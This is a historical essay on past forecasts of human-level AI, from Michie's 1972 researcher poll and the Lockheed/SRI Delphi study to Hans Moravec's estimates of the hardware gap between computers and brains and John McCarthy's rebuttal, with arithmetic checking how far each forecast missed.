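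In the interview, Minsky said that he had really agreed with John McCarthy that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, and the range does not fit well with his 1967 forecast of a "generation". The *Life* quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970, and his later memory is not much better. The textbook is the most reliable evidence, because he wrote it himself at the time. Whoever was responsible for the forecast of three to eight years, no such machine had been built when that period ended in 1978.

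### Degree, rate and easy tasks

The belief that human and machine intelligence differ only in degree does not seem to explain these errors. Chess is the clearest test of that belief, because players agree on what it means to be stronger and can measure it by results. Machines went from losing to a child to beating the world champion, and no barrier stopped them. The belief was therefore right about chess, but Simon's date was still wrong by a factor of four. In the formula, that means he overestimated ln r fourfold, underestimated ln G fourfold, or made some mixture of the two mistakes.

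Misleading early successes probably explain much of this. Within a few years, researchers had gone from no programs to programs for logic, geometry, checkers and chess. But how quickly researchers write the first program for a task is little guide to how quickly they can improve it to human level. Researchers had also sensibly started with tasks that had exact rules and short solutions. Dreyfus quotes the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel describing the same pattern in machine translation, where researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

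The forecasts about general intelligence needed another assumption, that progress on one task is progress on the rest. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed they would reach the core of human intellectual behaviour if they could understand great chess playing. Muehlhauser suggests that this belief encouraged their optimism. If they had been right, Deep Blue would have been close to a general intelligence, but it could only play chess. They were in effect assuming that intelligence has one dimension, which does not follow from the claim that machines and people differ in degree.

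People who still believed that intelligence was a matter of degree also changed their dates or gave none. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could lead, at greater expense, to one with that of a baby, and then to "the baby Newton and better". He expected all this by 1978. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years. Papert treated intelligence as a spectrum and defended Simon's honesty over the chess prediction, but he gave no date of his own. He expected a truly intelligent system to be very large, and he thought the main obstacles were money and the shortage of talented people. The growth of funding and talent could not be estimated from a chess program.

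When Staples interviewed Simon in *Computer Intelligence* (1983), Simon still saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. By then all four of his ten-year deadlines had passed, and so had the twenty-year one if it ran from 1960. His belief contributed something to the forecasts, since someone who thought machines lacked an essential ingredient would have expected them to stop short, but it gave him no reason to choose ten years over forty.

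## Donald Michie's checklist and the 1972 poll of researchers

Minsky had measured progress by the number of compartments of intellect that machines had entered. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker and former geneticist who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, asked how many abilities a single machine could combine. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), an article in the journal *Nature*, he listed seven that he required of an "integrated cognitive system". It must be able to:

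- form an internal representation of its surroundings, covering the features that bear on its task;
- use the representation to make plans;
- sense chosen parts of its surroundings as it acts, and switch between branches of the plan according to what it finds;
- recover when a plan goes wrong;
- cope with complex and ill-structured surroundings;
- accept new goals and work out its own ways of reaching them;
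- learn from past failures and successes by revising and extending its representation inductively.

Michie wanted a laboratory-scale "working model" that would indicate that something better was feasible. He did not expect this first system to do any of the seven things on his checklist well, but he would not count a program as AI, however good it was as software, unless it could do most of them.

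Michie's example was the guidance software on the Apollo spacecraft. He called it an acknowledged masterpiece but gave it a significant mark for only one item on his checklist, the third. The software did not need to plan, because its programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. They could do this because simple equations describe everything relevant that can happen to a spacecraft on its way to the moon and back. Michie compared the result to the elaborate reflexes of an insect.

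A walk to the tobacconist is much harder to program. The stairs may be swept, unswept or blocked, the front door may be open, shut or locked, and the weather may be bright, dull, wet or windy. These three features allow 36 combinations, and ten features with three possibilities each would allow 59,049. Nobody can write a routine for every case, so the machine has to work out what to do.

People tend to underestimate tasks such as finding their way around a house or picking things up because they are so good at them. Michie wrote that "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks" and that nobody has told him so. An amateur chess player can see that grandmasters are better, but there are no amateurs at these everyday tasks to notice the skill involved.

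Michie thought that a vehicle exploring Mars by itself would need all seven abilities, and that putting one into service would require a ten-year research programme. When NASA landed its first Mars rover in 1997, people on Earth still chose where it went and sent it commands each day.

### A score out of seven

Michie judged that by 1973 each of the seven abilities existed in at least one experimental system, and that some systems had most of them. One of the more complete was STRIPS, which the Stanford Research Institute had written for the robot Shakey. STRIPS worked out a sequence of moves to reach a given goal, such as getting a box into a particular room without ever leaving a box and a wedge in the same room. It could often repair a plan that had failed, and it stored successful plans so that it could reuse parts of them.

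The ability that Michie considered central to intelligence, inductive generalization, was also the one that researchers understood least. It means inferring a general rule from particular cases, as when a child who has met a few dogs recognises the next one. Michie nevertheless thought that complete working models "at the most primitive level" were not very far off. He called the time needed to bring them close to human performance "a topic for separate consideration".

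That last remark shows that Michie was more careful than Simon or Minsky, since he distinguished having an ability from having as much of it as a person does. His score still cannot measure how far a machine is from human level, because it stops at seven. If the best system had scored four in 1968 and six in 1973, a forecaster could have extrapolated to seven about two and a half years later, but the trend would have ended there. A machine with a full score could still be far below human level, as with Minsky's compartments.

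Even the primitive complete system took longer than "not very far off" suggests. Muehlhauser quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". By the time Hillis joined it a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s.

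Michie's examples suggest why progress was hard to extrapolate. He called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of AI researchers, and argued that stored knowledge was the way to contain it. DENDRAL, a program that identified organic compounds from mass spectrometer readings, could outperform postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compound. One amine's chemical formula allowed 14,715,813 molecular structures. DENDRAL cut these to 1,284,792 using its theory of chemical stability and the spectrometer readings, and to one when it also used the number of methyl groups in the molecule.

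A checkerboard puzzle illustrates the same point. The solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can exactly cover the 62 squares left after two opposite corners are removed. A program that tries one arrangement after another soon has too many to check, and a larger board has far more. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the two missing squares are the same colour, so the task is impossible on any board with an even number of squares along each side. Michie wrote that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent such helpful representations of a problem for itself.

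For a program that examined every candidate in turn, the fact about methyl groups helped as much as doubling its speed about twenty times. The fact about colours helped more than any number of doublings could, because it works on a board of any size. If progress depends on finding facts like these, it will come in jumps of very different sizes, and the growth factor r in t = ln G / ln r will not be constant. The ability to find such facts is also a good candidate for the ingredient that such a formula leaves out.

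### Sixty-seven opinions

Michie accepted that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he could only record opinions. He reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Later readers were unsure whether he had run the poll himself, but the historian Rosamund Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, traced the questionnaire to him through the Rockefeller Foundation's archives.

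The respondents estimated how many years it would be before there was a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie's article does not define this level, so one respondent may have been thinking of a machine that could pass for a person in conversation and another of one that could walk to the tobacconist. According to Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, there seem to have been only five possible answers, the longest of which was more than fifty years.

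Michie published the results as a graph. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, printed a table of what appears to be the same data, from which Muehlhauser took these percentages:

| Years until adult human level | Share of respondents | When the answer fell due |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% | by 1992 |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | by 2022 |
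| More than 50 | 42% | after 2022 |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, reasonably describes respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Somewhat inconsistently, it also reports that almost all of them expected human-level systems to take over twenty years, when only about three quarters did. This would be accurate if it meant "twenty years or more" and hardly anyone had chosen a shorter time.

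The poll offered so few options that each answer covers a wide range. Grace gives the median as 50 years, but points out that someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50. If the true expectations in the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014.

Respondents also could not express much uncertainty. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". No single option on Michie's questionnaire covers that range. Someone with McCarthy's view who had to choose one might have ticked fifty, ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one, and would have looked much more confident than he was.

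### How the answers turned out

The 27 per cent who answered twenty years or fewer were wrong, since no computer in 1992 had anything like the general intelligence of an adult.

The fifty-year forecasts, which pointed to 2022, were also wrong. By then the best language models could write fluent prose and working code, but they were still unreliable at long tasks that competent adults manage, and no robot could have done the tobacconist's errand in an unfamiliar street. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a panel of machine learning researchers still thought high-level machine intelligence was decades away, giving it a 50% chance by 2076. The same people had earlier given 2062, but the panel was small and the change was not statistically significant.

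Of the 1972 respondents, 59 per cent chose a time that proved too short. The other 42 per cent have been right so far, but "more than fifty years" was a very broad answer. It covers both 2023 and 2500, and was presumably also the nearest option for anyone who thought it would never happen.

A missed date does not show that a forecaster reasoned badly. Muehlhauser notes that respondents do not seem to have given their confidence levels. Someone who chose fifty years may have meant that human-level machines were nearly certain by 2022, or only that they were slightly more likely than not. In the second case, the forecaster thought a miss almost as likely as a hit, so missing the date is little evidence of bad reasoning. Having 67 respondents does not help distinguish these possibilities, because they were all forecasting the same event.

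The forecasts missed by very different amounts, however. For illustration, if everyone agreed that a machine reached adult human level in 2030, 58 years after the poll, the twenty-year answer would have been too short by a factor of 2.9 and the fifty-year answer by a factor of only 1.16. Simon's ten-year forecast for chess was too short by a factor of four.

Michie reported the numbers without the respondents' reasons. A respondent may have compared the speeds of computers and brains, thought about how long Samuel's checkers program had taken to develop, or picked the option that felt right. The poll is good evidence that researchers in 1972 disagreed about the date, but it includes no method for estimating it.

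### Takeover and the Serbelloni meeting

Michie also asked respondents whether achieving the field's goals would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, cause it to atrophy or leave it unaffected. Most expected success to enhance it. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

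These answers show little about when respondents expected human-level machines. The question was about an ultimate takeover, so one respondent could consider the risk substantial while expecting such machines to be two centuries away, and another could expect them by 1990 but be confident that people would keep control.

Michie had already tried the questions on a smaller group. In June 1972 he and nine others met for five days at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, as guests of the Rockefeller Foundation, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. All were computer scientists from universities and industry, including McCarthy, except Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie gave everyone two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, presumably to see whether the discussion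 changed any minds.

McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate" about social effects, and Balfour also doubted that the time was right. The group acknowledged in its signed conclusion that computing and automation were already having important social consequences. But it called for no action and said machine intelligence needed more time to develop to "any significant degree".

In practice the group speculated a good deal. One member, Cordell Green, wrote an outline of their discussions. It lists loss of freedom as machines took over decisions, loss of control over systems too complex to understand, and "aids for political megalomaniacs". It also mentions cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence.

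Powell thinks it was disingenuous to claim that it was too early. She argues that threats to funding and the members' own hopes for the technology made them reluctant to accept limits on their research. Michie knew when he was setting the agenda that James Lighthill's report to the British government was likely to divert money from his laboratory. The early plans were for a meeting about threats, and the final outline added benefits.

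Her case is strongest for Michie, whose letters she quotes, and she says more research is needed on how such motives affected each of the others. The members could also have been sincere. Someone can list dangers and still think it too early to choose remedies, because the right remedy may depend on how the machines work. But this would have been a risky position for anyone who, like a quarter of Michie's later respondents, expected human-level machines within twenty years, because laws and institutions can take that long to change.

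Michie wanted to continue. He asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study and tried to hold another meeting in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants.

### Dates for products

In a study described in the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum (1974), Oscar Firschein, Martin Fischler, Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute asked about particular products instead of human-level intelligence. They first gave a list of 21 products to a workshop of engineers, who had to imagine advising the board of a company called International Artificial Intelligence Products. The workshop judged that about 13 of the products were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years.

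 A separate panel of 41 AI specialists took part in a Delphi study, a method for collecting expert judgements over several rounds. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously, sees a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. This study had three rounds and took about five hours of each expert's time. It produced these dates for the first prototypes:

| Product | Prototype expected |
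|---|---|
| System that recognises people by voice, fingerprint or face | late 1970s |
| Factory robot that coordinates sight and movement | about 1980 |
| Game player that learns a new game as a person would | by 1980 |
| Tutor that responds nearly as well as a human teacher | early 1980s |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | mid-1980s |

The forecasts were most accurate for narrow tasks. By the early 1980s, police forces were searching fingerprint files by computer, and factories had some robots with simple vision. The typewriter that takes dictation came much later. Software for ordinary continuous dictation went on general sale in 1997, and Microsoft researchers first reported matching professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls in 2016, about thirty years after the panel's date. In 2017 the program AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game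 shogi, but it learned each by playing millions of games against itself rather than being taught as a person would be.

The gap in vocabulary between existing machines and the typewriter could be measured, but it was a misleading guide to the difficulty. In 1974 a machine could reliably transcribe 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time. Going from 100 words to 20,000 in ten years would require growth of about 70 per cent a year, which may not have sounded absurd. But a larger vocabulary would not be enough to transcribe continuous speech. As Firschein and his co-authors explained, a computer cannot even divide such speech into words without information about the structure of the language and often about the meaning of what is said.

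They also acknowledged that forecasters tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate what is possible in the longer term. Some panellists answered half-heartedly, and experts rated their own expertise modestly while novices inflated theirs, which made it hard to give the experts more weight. The panellists also saw one another's answers, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among 41 people who had answered independently.

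The summary of the same 1973 paper describes machines as "still remote" from anything comparable in complexity to human thought. The paper also lists the inability to find a good representation of a problem among the field's unsolved difficulties, as Michie did. Researchers could therefore be decades too optimistic about a dictation machine without thinking that human-level intelligence was near.

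### Was the field over-optimistic?

Critics often say that AI researchers have been promising since the 1950s that human-level machines are about twenty years away. Some evidence supports this. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions that gave a date for AI and found that the most common put it 15 to 25 years in the future. Experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Evidence from the early years includes the forecasts by Simon, Minsky and Good, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's later claim that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

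Grace thinks that Michie's poll is evidence against the charge. Its median of fifty years was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, although its respondents had seen far fewer years of disappointment. If the median were 42 years, most of the difference would disappear, but the 1972 group would still be no more optimistic than later ones. Grace also compares sample sizes. She counts 63 respondents to Michie's 67, perhaps because a few skipped the question, while the collection of published predictions she used, gathered by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains only eleven others from before 1980. An apparent second poll from the period in that collection was also Michie's, taken from the paper by Firschein and his colleagues.

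Published predictions are also a poor sample of what researchers believe. About 70 per cent of the 65 predictions that Muehlhauser sorted came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The vast majority of early AI publications contained no prediction of how soon human-level machines would arrive, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

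Even a modest difference in willingness to publish could have a large effect. Take a field with the same opinions as Michie's respondents. Suppose that one in ten of those who expect success within twenty years says so in print, but only 3 per cent of the middle group and 1 per cent of those who expect it to take more than fifty years. About two thirds of the published forecasts will then be for twenty years or less, although only about a quarter of the field believes them. (The publication rates are invented.)

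Opinion was also divided before 1972. At a panel discussion in 1961, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how far they believed computers resembled brains or could think. The chart ran from people who saw computers as glorified slide rules to people who felt that computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center", on the believers' side. Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, and he gave no date for human-level machines.

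However, the poll cannot show that the whole field was so cautious in 1960. By 1972 researchers had seen Simon's deadlines pass and machine translation lose its American government funding, and some had probably changed their minds. Grace accepts that the earliest researchers may have been extremely optimistic. Michie also did not say how he chose his respondents or how many people declined to answer. Those who worked only "close to" the field may have been less hopeful than those in it.

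Grace's comparison shows that the respondents were no more optimistic than later researchers, but most of them still expected human-level machines too soon, so a mild charge of over-optimism is fair. Nearly three quarters expected it to take more than twenty years, so the poll does not support the stronger charge that the field was always promising success in twenty years. Michie's published numbers were also much less optimistic than Simon's or Minsky's, although Powell places his use of numerical forecasts in a tradition of over-optimistic projections.

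According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow tasks such as configuring orders for computers. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

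## Hans Moravec's estimate of a million-fold hardware gap

Hardware gave forecasters a unit of measurement, which chess programs and theorem provers had not. Engineers can count the bits in a computer's memory or the operations its processor performs each second, and anyone willing to guess the same figure for a brain can estimate the gap. Hans Moravec did this in 1976, as a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory, and concluded that the computers he used were about a million times too slow. Turing and Good had already made similar comparisons.

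### Turing's digits and Good's pulses

In a 1947 lecture described in KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, Turing compared the storage of the brain with that of the ACE, a computer he had designed. He put the brain's memory at about 10 billion binary digits and the ACE's at about 200,000, a 50,000-fold gap. In his 1950 paper, he reported estimates for the brain of between 10 billion and a million billion digits, and preferred the lower ones. He suspected that most of this storage held visual impressions, and thought a billion digits would probably be enough for his conversational game, at least against a blind opponent. Engineers could already build a memory of 10 million digits, so the gap for the game was only a hundredfold.

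Turing even used storage to answer a claim about differences in kind. When some critics said that a machine could never behave in as many different ways as a man, he replied that this was "just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity". That goes too far, because a large memory makes varied behaviour possible, but a programmer or a learning process still has to fill it with something useful.

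In 1950 Turing forecast that in about fifty years, a computer with a billion digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Growing from 10 million digits to a billion in that time requires just under 10 per cent a year, and memory grew much faster. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had about a billion digits of working memory and far more on disk. But no program played the game that well until at least 2014, when a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old boy arguably did. Language models did so much more convincingly in the 2020s.

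Good set a higher standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, so he wrote it after guessing 1978 and before giving the later date of 1994. The website SuperintelligenceRecord lists the forecast as incorrect in its entry on Good. The century did end without an ultraintelligent machine, but that is only weak evidence against a forecast worded so cautiously.

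In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Good also compared the speeds of computers and brains. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but thought that an ultraintelligent machine would still have to do a great many things at once. Suppose a brain has 10 billion neurons that all work simultaneously. A component that is a million times faster can do the work of a million neurons in turn, so the machine needs 10,000 such components working in parallel. This comparison is useful to a designer, but it can't be used to forecast a date because it includes no rate of growth.

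### Octopuses, whales and shingles

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, wrote that evolution has produced "a continuum of complexities of behavior" from viruses to mammals, and he matched points along it to numbers of neurons. About a hundred neurons run most animals that stay fixed in one place. A thousand are enough for a slug, a million for a bee and a billion for vision that forms images, while animals close to human intelligence have about a hundred billion. Armer's continuum had many dimensions, most of them with no unit of measurement, but Moravec's has only the number of neurons, which biologists can count.

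He then argued that intelligence may be easier to build than people assume, because evolution has produced it several times. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves. Yet Moravec described a film in which an octopus tries repeatedly to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, and finally wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Most birds do better than most mammals at certain learning tasks, using parts of the brain that mammals do not have. Elephants that wore bells learned to stuff the bells with mud so that they could steal bananas at night.

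These cases are good evidence that evolution can reach moderate intelligence by more than one route, but weaker evidence about the human level, since Moravec accepted that no other species has developed a culture like ours. They also do not show how long engineers will take. Evolution took about a billion years to get from the first neurons to people. Moravec expected technology to be faster by orders of magnitude, but that does not give a number of years.

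Moravec's scale also gives the sperm whale more processing power than a human, in a chart he published with *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), which he revised in 1978. Either sperm whales are more intelligent than we are, or processing power is a poor measure of intelligence. Moravec was willing to consider the first possibility. He wrote in his first essay that modern man was "probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet". His adviser, John McCarthy, objected that man probably was, and Moravec changed "probably" to "perhaps" in the 1978 version.

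Moravec compared AI with flight. Flying with too little power for the weight is "heartbreakingly difficult", he wrote, but with enough power a roof shingle will fly. Ahl had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from aircraft, that people flew once they understood lift. The Wright brothers needed both understanding and power. They learned to control an aircraft by flying gliders, then needed a light engine to keep one in the air.

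Moravec thought AI researchers were wasting years on clever ways to save computation, and his own work was an example. He was trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, so he often needed hours to find out whether a change had helped. Taking pictures more often than every two feet would almost certainly have improved the results with very little extra programming, but each run would have taken far too long.

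### Two routes to a million

The computer in Moravec's comparison was the PDP-10, which most AI laboratories used. He started with vision, because biologists understood the retina fairly well. Its neurons perform simple operations on the whole image, such as picking out edges. The human optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points, or pixels. He reckoned that the visual cortex was a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, and that the eye handles ten images a second. If the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, it performs

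1,000 × 10 = 10,000 million-pixel operations a second.

An efficient program on the PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to perform one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million pixels are about 16 times as many, so one million-pixel operation would take 160 seconds. The brain is therefore faster by a factor of

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec divided this by ten, because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He then rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

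For the whole brain he wanted a measure that did not depend on the task. In its simplest form, his "compute power" is

log₂ N / t

where N is the number of states that a device could move to next, all equally likely, and t is the time the move takes. A device with two possible next states has a compute power of one bit per move, and a device with eight has three.

He made four assumptions about the brain, which he admitted were "not unassailable":

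- the processing happens in neurons and their connections, rather than in molecules such as nucleic acids;
- the brain uses its neurons reasonably efficiently;
- a neuron is a simple switch, either firing or not firing, that can change about once a millisecond;
- there are about 40 billion neurons.

On these assumptions a brain has 2^(40 billion) possible next states. Dividing the logarithm of that number, 40 billion bits, by a thousandth of a second gives 40 trillion bits a second.

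The PDP-10 carried out an instruction about every microsecond. There were 2⁵ instructions, 2⁴ registers and 2¹⁸ memory locations, which makes 2²⁷ possible combinations. That is 27 bits per instruction, or 27 million bits a second. But many instructions have the same effect in any order, so Moravec cut the figure to 8.5 million, then rounded it up to 10 million to allow for data arriving from disks. The ratio of 40 trillion to 10 million is 4 million, which he described as about a million.

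Moravec's estimate assumes 40 billion neurons, about half the modern count of around 86 billion, but this is its smallest problem. Treating a neuron as a switch may undervalue it more seriously, because each neuron combines signals from thousands of others. On the other hand, few neurons fire anywhere near the assumed thousand times a second. The measure is also strange, because it gives 40 billion coins tossed a thousand times a second the same compute power as the brain in his estimate, even though the coins compute nothing.

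Moravec's own figures also give a much smaller gap. He supposed that a processor might contain 100,000 switching devices, each able to change state in a ten-millionth of a second. Counting these the way he counted neurons gives a trillion bits a second, a fortieth of his figure for the brain. The million-fold figure compares everything a brain's parts could do with the much narrower range a PDP-10 can do while executing instructions. He acknowledged this, and his choice was fair because nobody could rewire a processor for every new task.

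The vision estimate is the stronger of the two because it compares times for similar operations. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec argued that the estimates agreed, since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain. But he converted 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour, apparently by mistake. The correct figure is 36 million, which means vision alone would require about 1.2 million PDP-10s and the whole brain about 12 million. He may instead have been applying his earlier tenfold discount without mentioning it.

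### From a million-fold gap to 1986

Moravec planned to connect many small computers rather than make one computer a million times faster. In 1976 a small processor called the LSI-11 cost under $500 in bulk, and another $500 bought enough memory to make it only somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million of these machines would cost $1 billion. To bring the total down to $1 million, about the price of a large computer for a laboratory, costs had to fall a thousandfold.

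Moravec compiled a price curve going back to the early 1950s, when a transistor cost $100. By 1960 it cost $1, and by 1965, as part of an integrated circuit, 8 cents. He concluded that the price of an electronic function fell tenfold every five years, once he included gains in speed and reliability. But he expected a burst of faster progress, because manufacturers were about to put microprocessors into washing machines, televisions and cars. He predicted that prices would fall a hundredfold in the first five years and tenfold in the next five. After this thousandfold drop, a million dollars would buy the hardware for human equivalence in about 1986.

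Without the burst, a thousandfold fall takes three five-year periods, and the date becomes 1991. Moravec's own prices give little support for the burst. He cited the boom in transistor radios in the early 1960s as a precedent, but on his figures transistor prices fell only 12.5-fold between 1960 and 1965. Pocket calculator prices fell fortyfold in six years and memory chip prices tenfold in three, which is fast but short of a hundredfold in five. The small computers on his list cost $100,000 in 1962, $10,000 in 1968 and $1,000 in 1974. Not counting any gain in speed, that tenfold fall every six years would give a date of 1994.

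Even these later dates were too early. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) measures computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The PDP-10 provided just under 1 MIPS. Moravec wrote that 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in a low-end personal computer in 1990, yet in 1976 he had already priced the LSI-11, a machine of nearly that power, at $1,000. The comparison is rough, because the 1976 price was for a processor and memory bought in bulk and the LSI-11 handled smaller numbers than a PDP-10, but it suggests that his starting price was much too low. In 1990 a million dollars would have bought about 1,000 MIPS of personal computers, and he needed a million MIPS.

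*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) allows a better estimate of the date. That year Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations a second. This is about 1.7 trillion operations a second, or 1.7 million MIPS, for each million dollars. So the machine that Moravec expected to be available in 1986 probably reached his price shortly before 2004, which makes his forecast wrong by more than fifteen years on the hardware alone.

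Moravec was more careful about how the machine would work. A million unconnected computers would be little use, so he adapted a sorting network invented by the engineer K. E. Batcher to let every processor send a message to any other. The hardware needed per processor grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. A network for 1,024 processors needs about four chips for each, and one for a million needs about 13. He also sketched parallel versions of the programming languages Lisp and Algol, but he had no comparable plan for the program that would make the machine intelligent.

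### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that there was no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough.

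These opinions are consistent. If researchers lack the right ideas, no amount of hardware guarantees success, but a good enough idea might need very little hardware. In terms of the formula t = ln G / ln r, McCarthy was denying that Moravec's G measured the distance to human level. He also believed that nobody could predict when the necessary breakthroughs would come, though he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase".

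McCarthy's best objection was to Moravec's claim that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that existing machines were just too slow for them. He called this "simply false" and used vision as an example. If seeing a picture takes a thousand simple operations and each takes 160 seconds, a PDP-10 needs 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 needs about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time. Anyone who knew a brute-force method of seeing could have shown that it worked on one picture by running it for two days.

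This refutes the claim that the solutions were known. But Moravec also wanted more power so that researchers could discover solutions by trying many ideas, and McCarthy's calculation shows how hard that was. At 44 hours a picture, testing one program on a hundred pictures would take six months. Showing it a million pictures, roughly the number that the successful vision systems of the early 2010s learned from, would take about 5,000 years.

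Later history favours Moravec on this point. The neural networks behind today's vision and language systems rest on ideas that few AI researchers were pursuing in 1976, as McCarthy's doubts would suggest, but the machines of the time were too weak to show how well those ideas worked. Later history gives less support to McCarthy's belief that existing computers were good enough. The PDP-10 had about a megabyte of memory, and nobody has come close to fitting human-level intelligence into that, although it is hard to prove that no such program exists.

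### A later date for a cheaper machine

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec still forecast that machines would think as well as people in ten years if the hardware arrived, but he made explicit the condition that "software development keeps pace". He expected software development to become easier because big computers are a great help to programmers.

*The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* changed the date. Moravec now started from the large scientific computers of 1978, which cost $10 million each and were about a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10. Matching a brain would take 10,000 of them and cost $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". He now assumed that costs would fall tenfold every five years for twenty years, without a burst. That is a factor of 10,000, so a single $10 million machine would be powerful enough by the end of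 the century.

The 1978 essay also reached a date without using hardware prices. Moravec wrote that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, as long again to reach "dumb vertebrates", and as long again to reach us. For technology, he dated electronic switches to 1920, the first electronic computers to 1950 and semi-intelligent machines to 1980. Another thirty-year step gives truly smart machines by 2010. This method extrapolates from two intervals, and the result depends on which inventions count as milestones. The even spacing also depends on judging the programs of 1980 to be semi-intelligent, which is the kind of judgement a forecast is supposed to help with.

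In the 1980s and 1990s Moravec based his estimates on the retina. According to the 1998 paper, a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

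The table shows how his forecasts changed. The third row is his recollection from 2004.

| Date of estimate | Operations a second needed | Price of the machine | Hardware expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1 trillion | $1 million | about 1986 |
| 1978 | 1 trillion | $10 million | by 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s |

Moravec's expected date moved back by about forty years, partly because he raised his target. In 1976 he wanted a million operations a second per dollar, and in 1998 he wanted 100,000 times as many. At his original rate of tenfold every five years, that increase takes an extra 25 years, which is more than half of the delay. The low starting price and the burst that he wrongly expected probably account for much of the rest.

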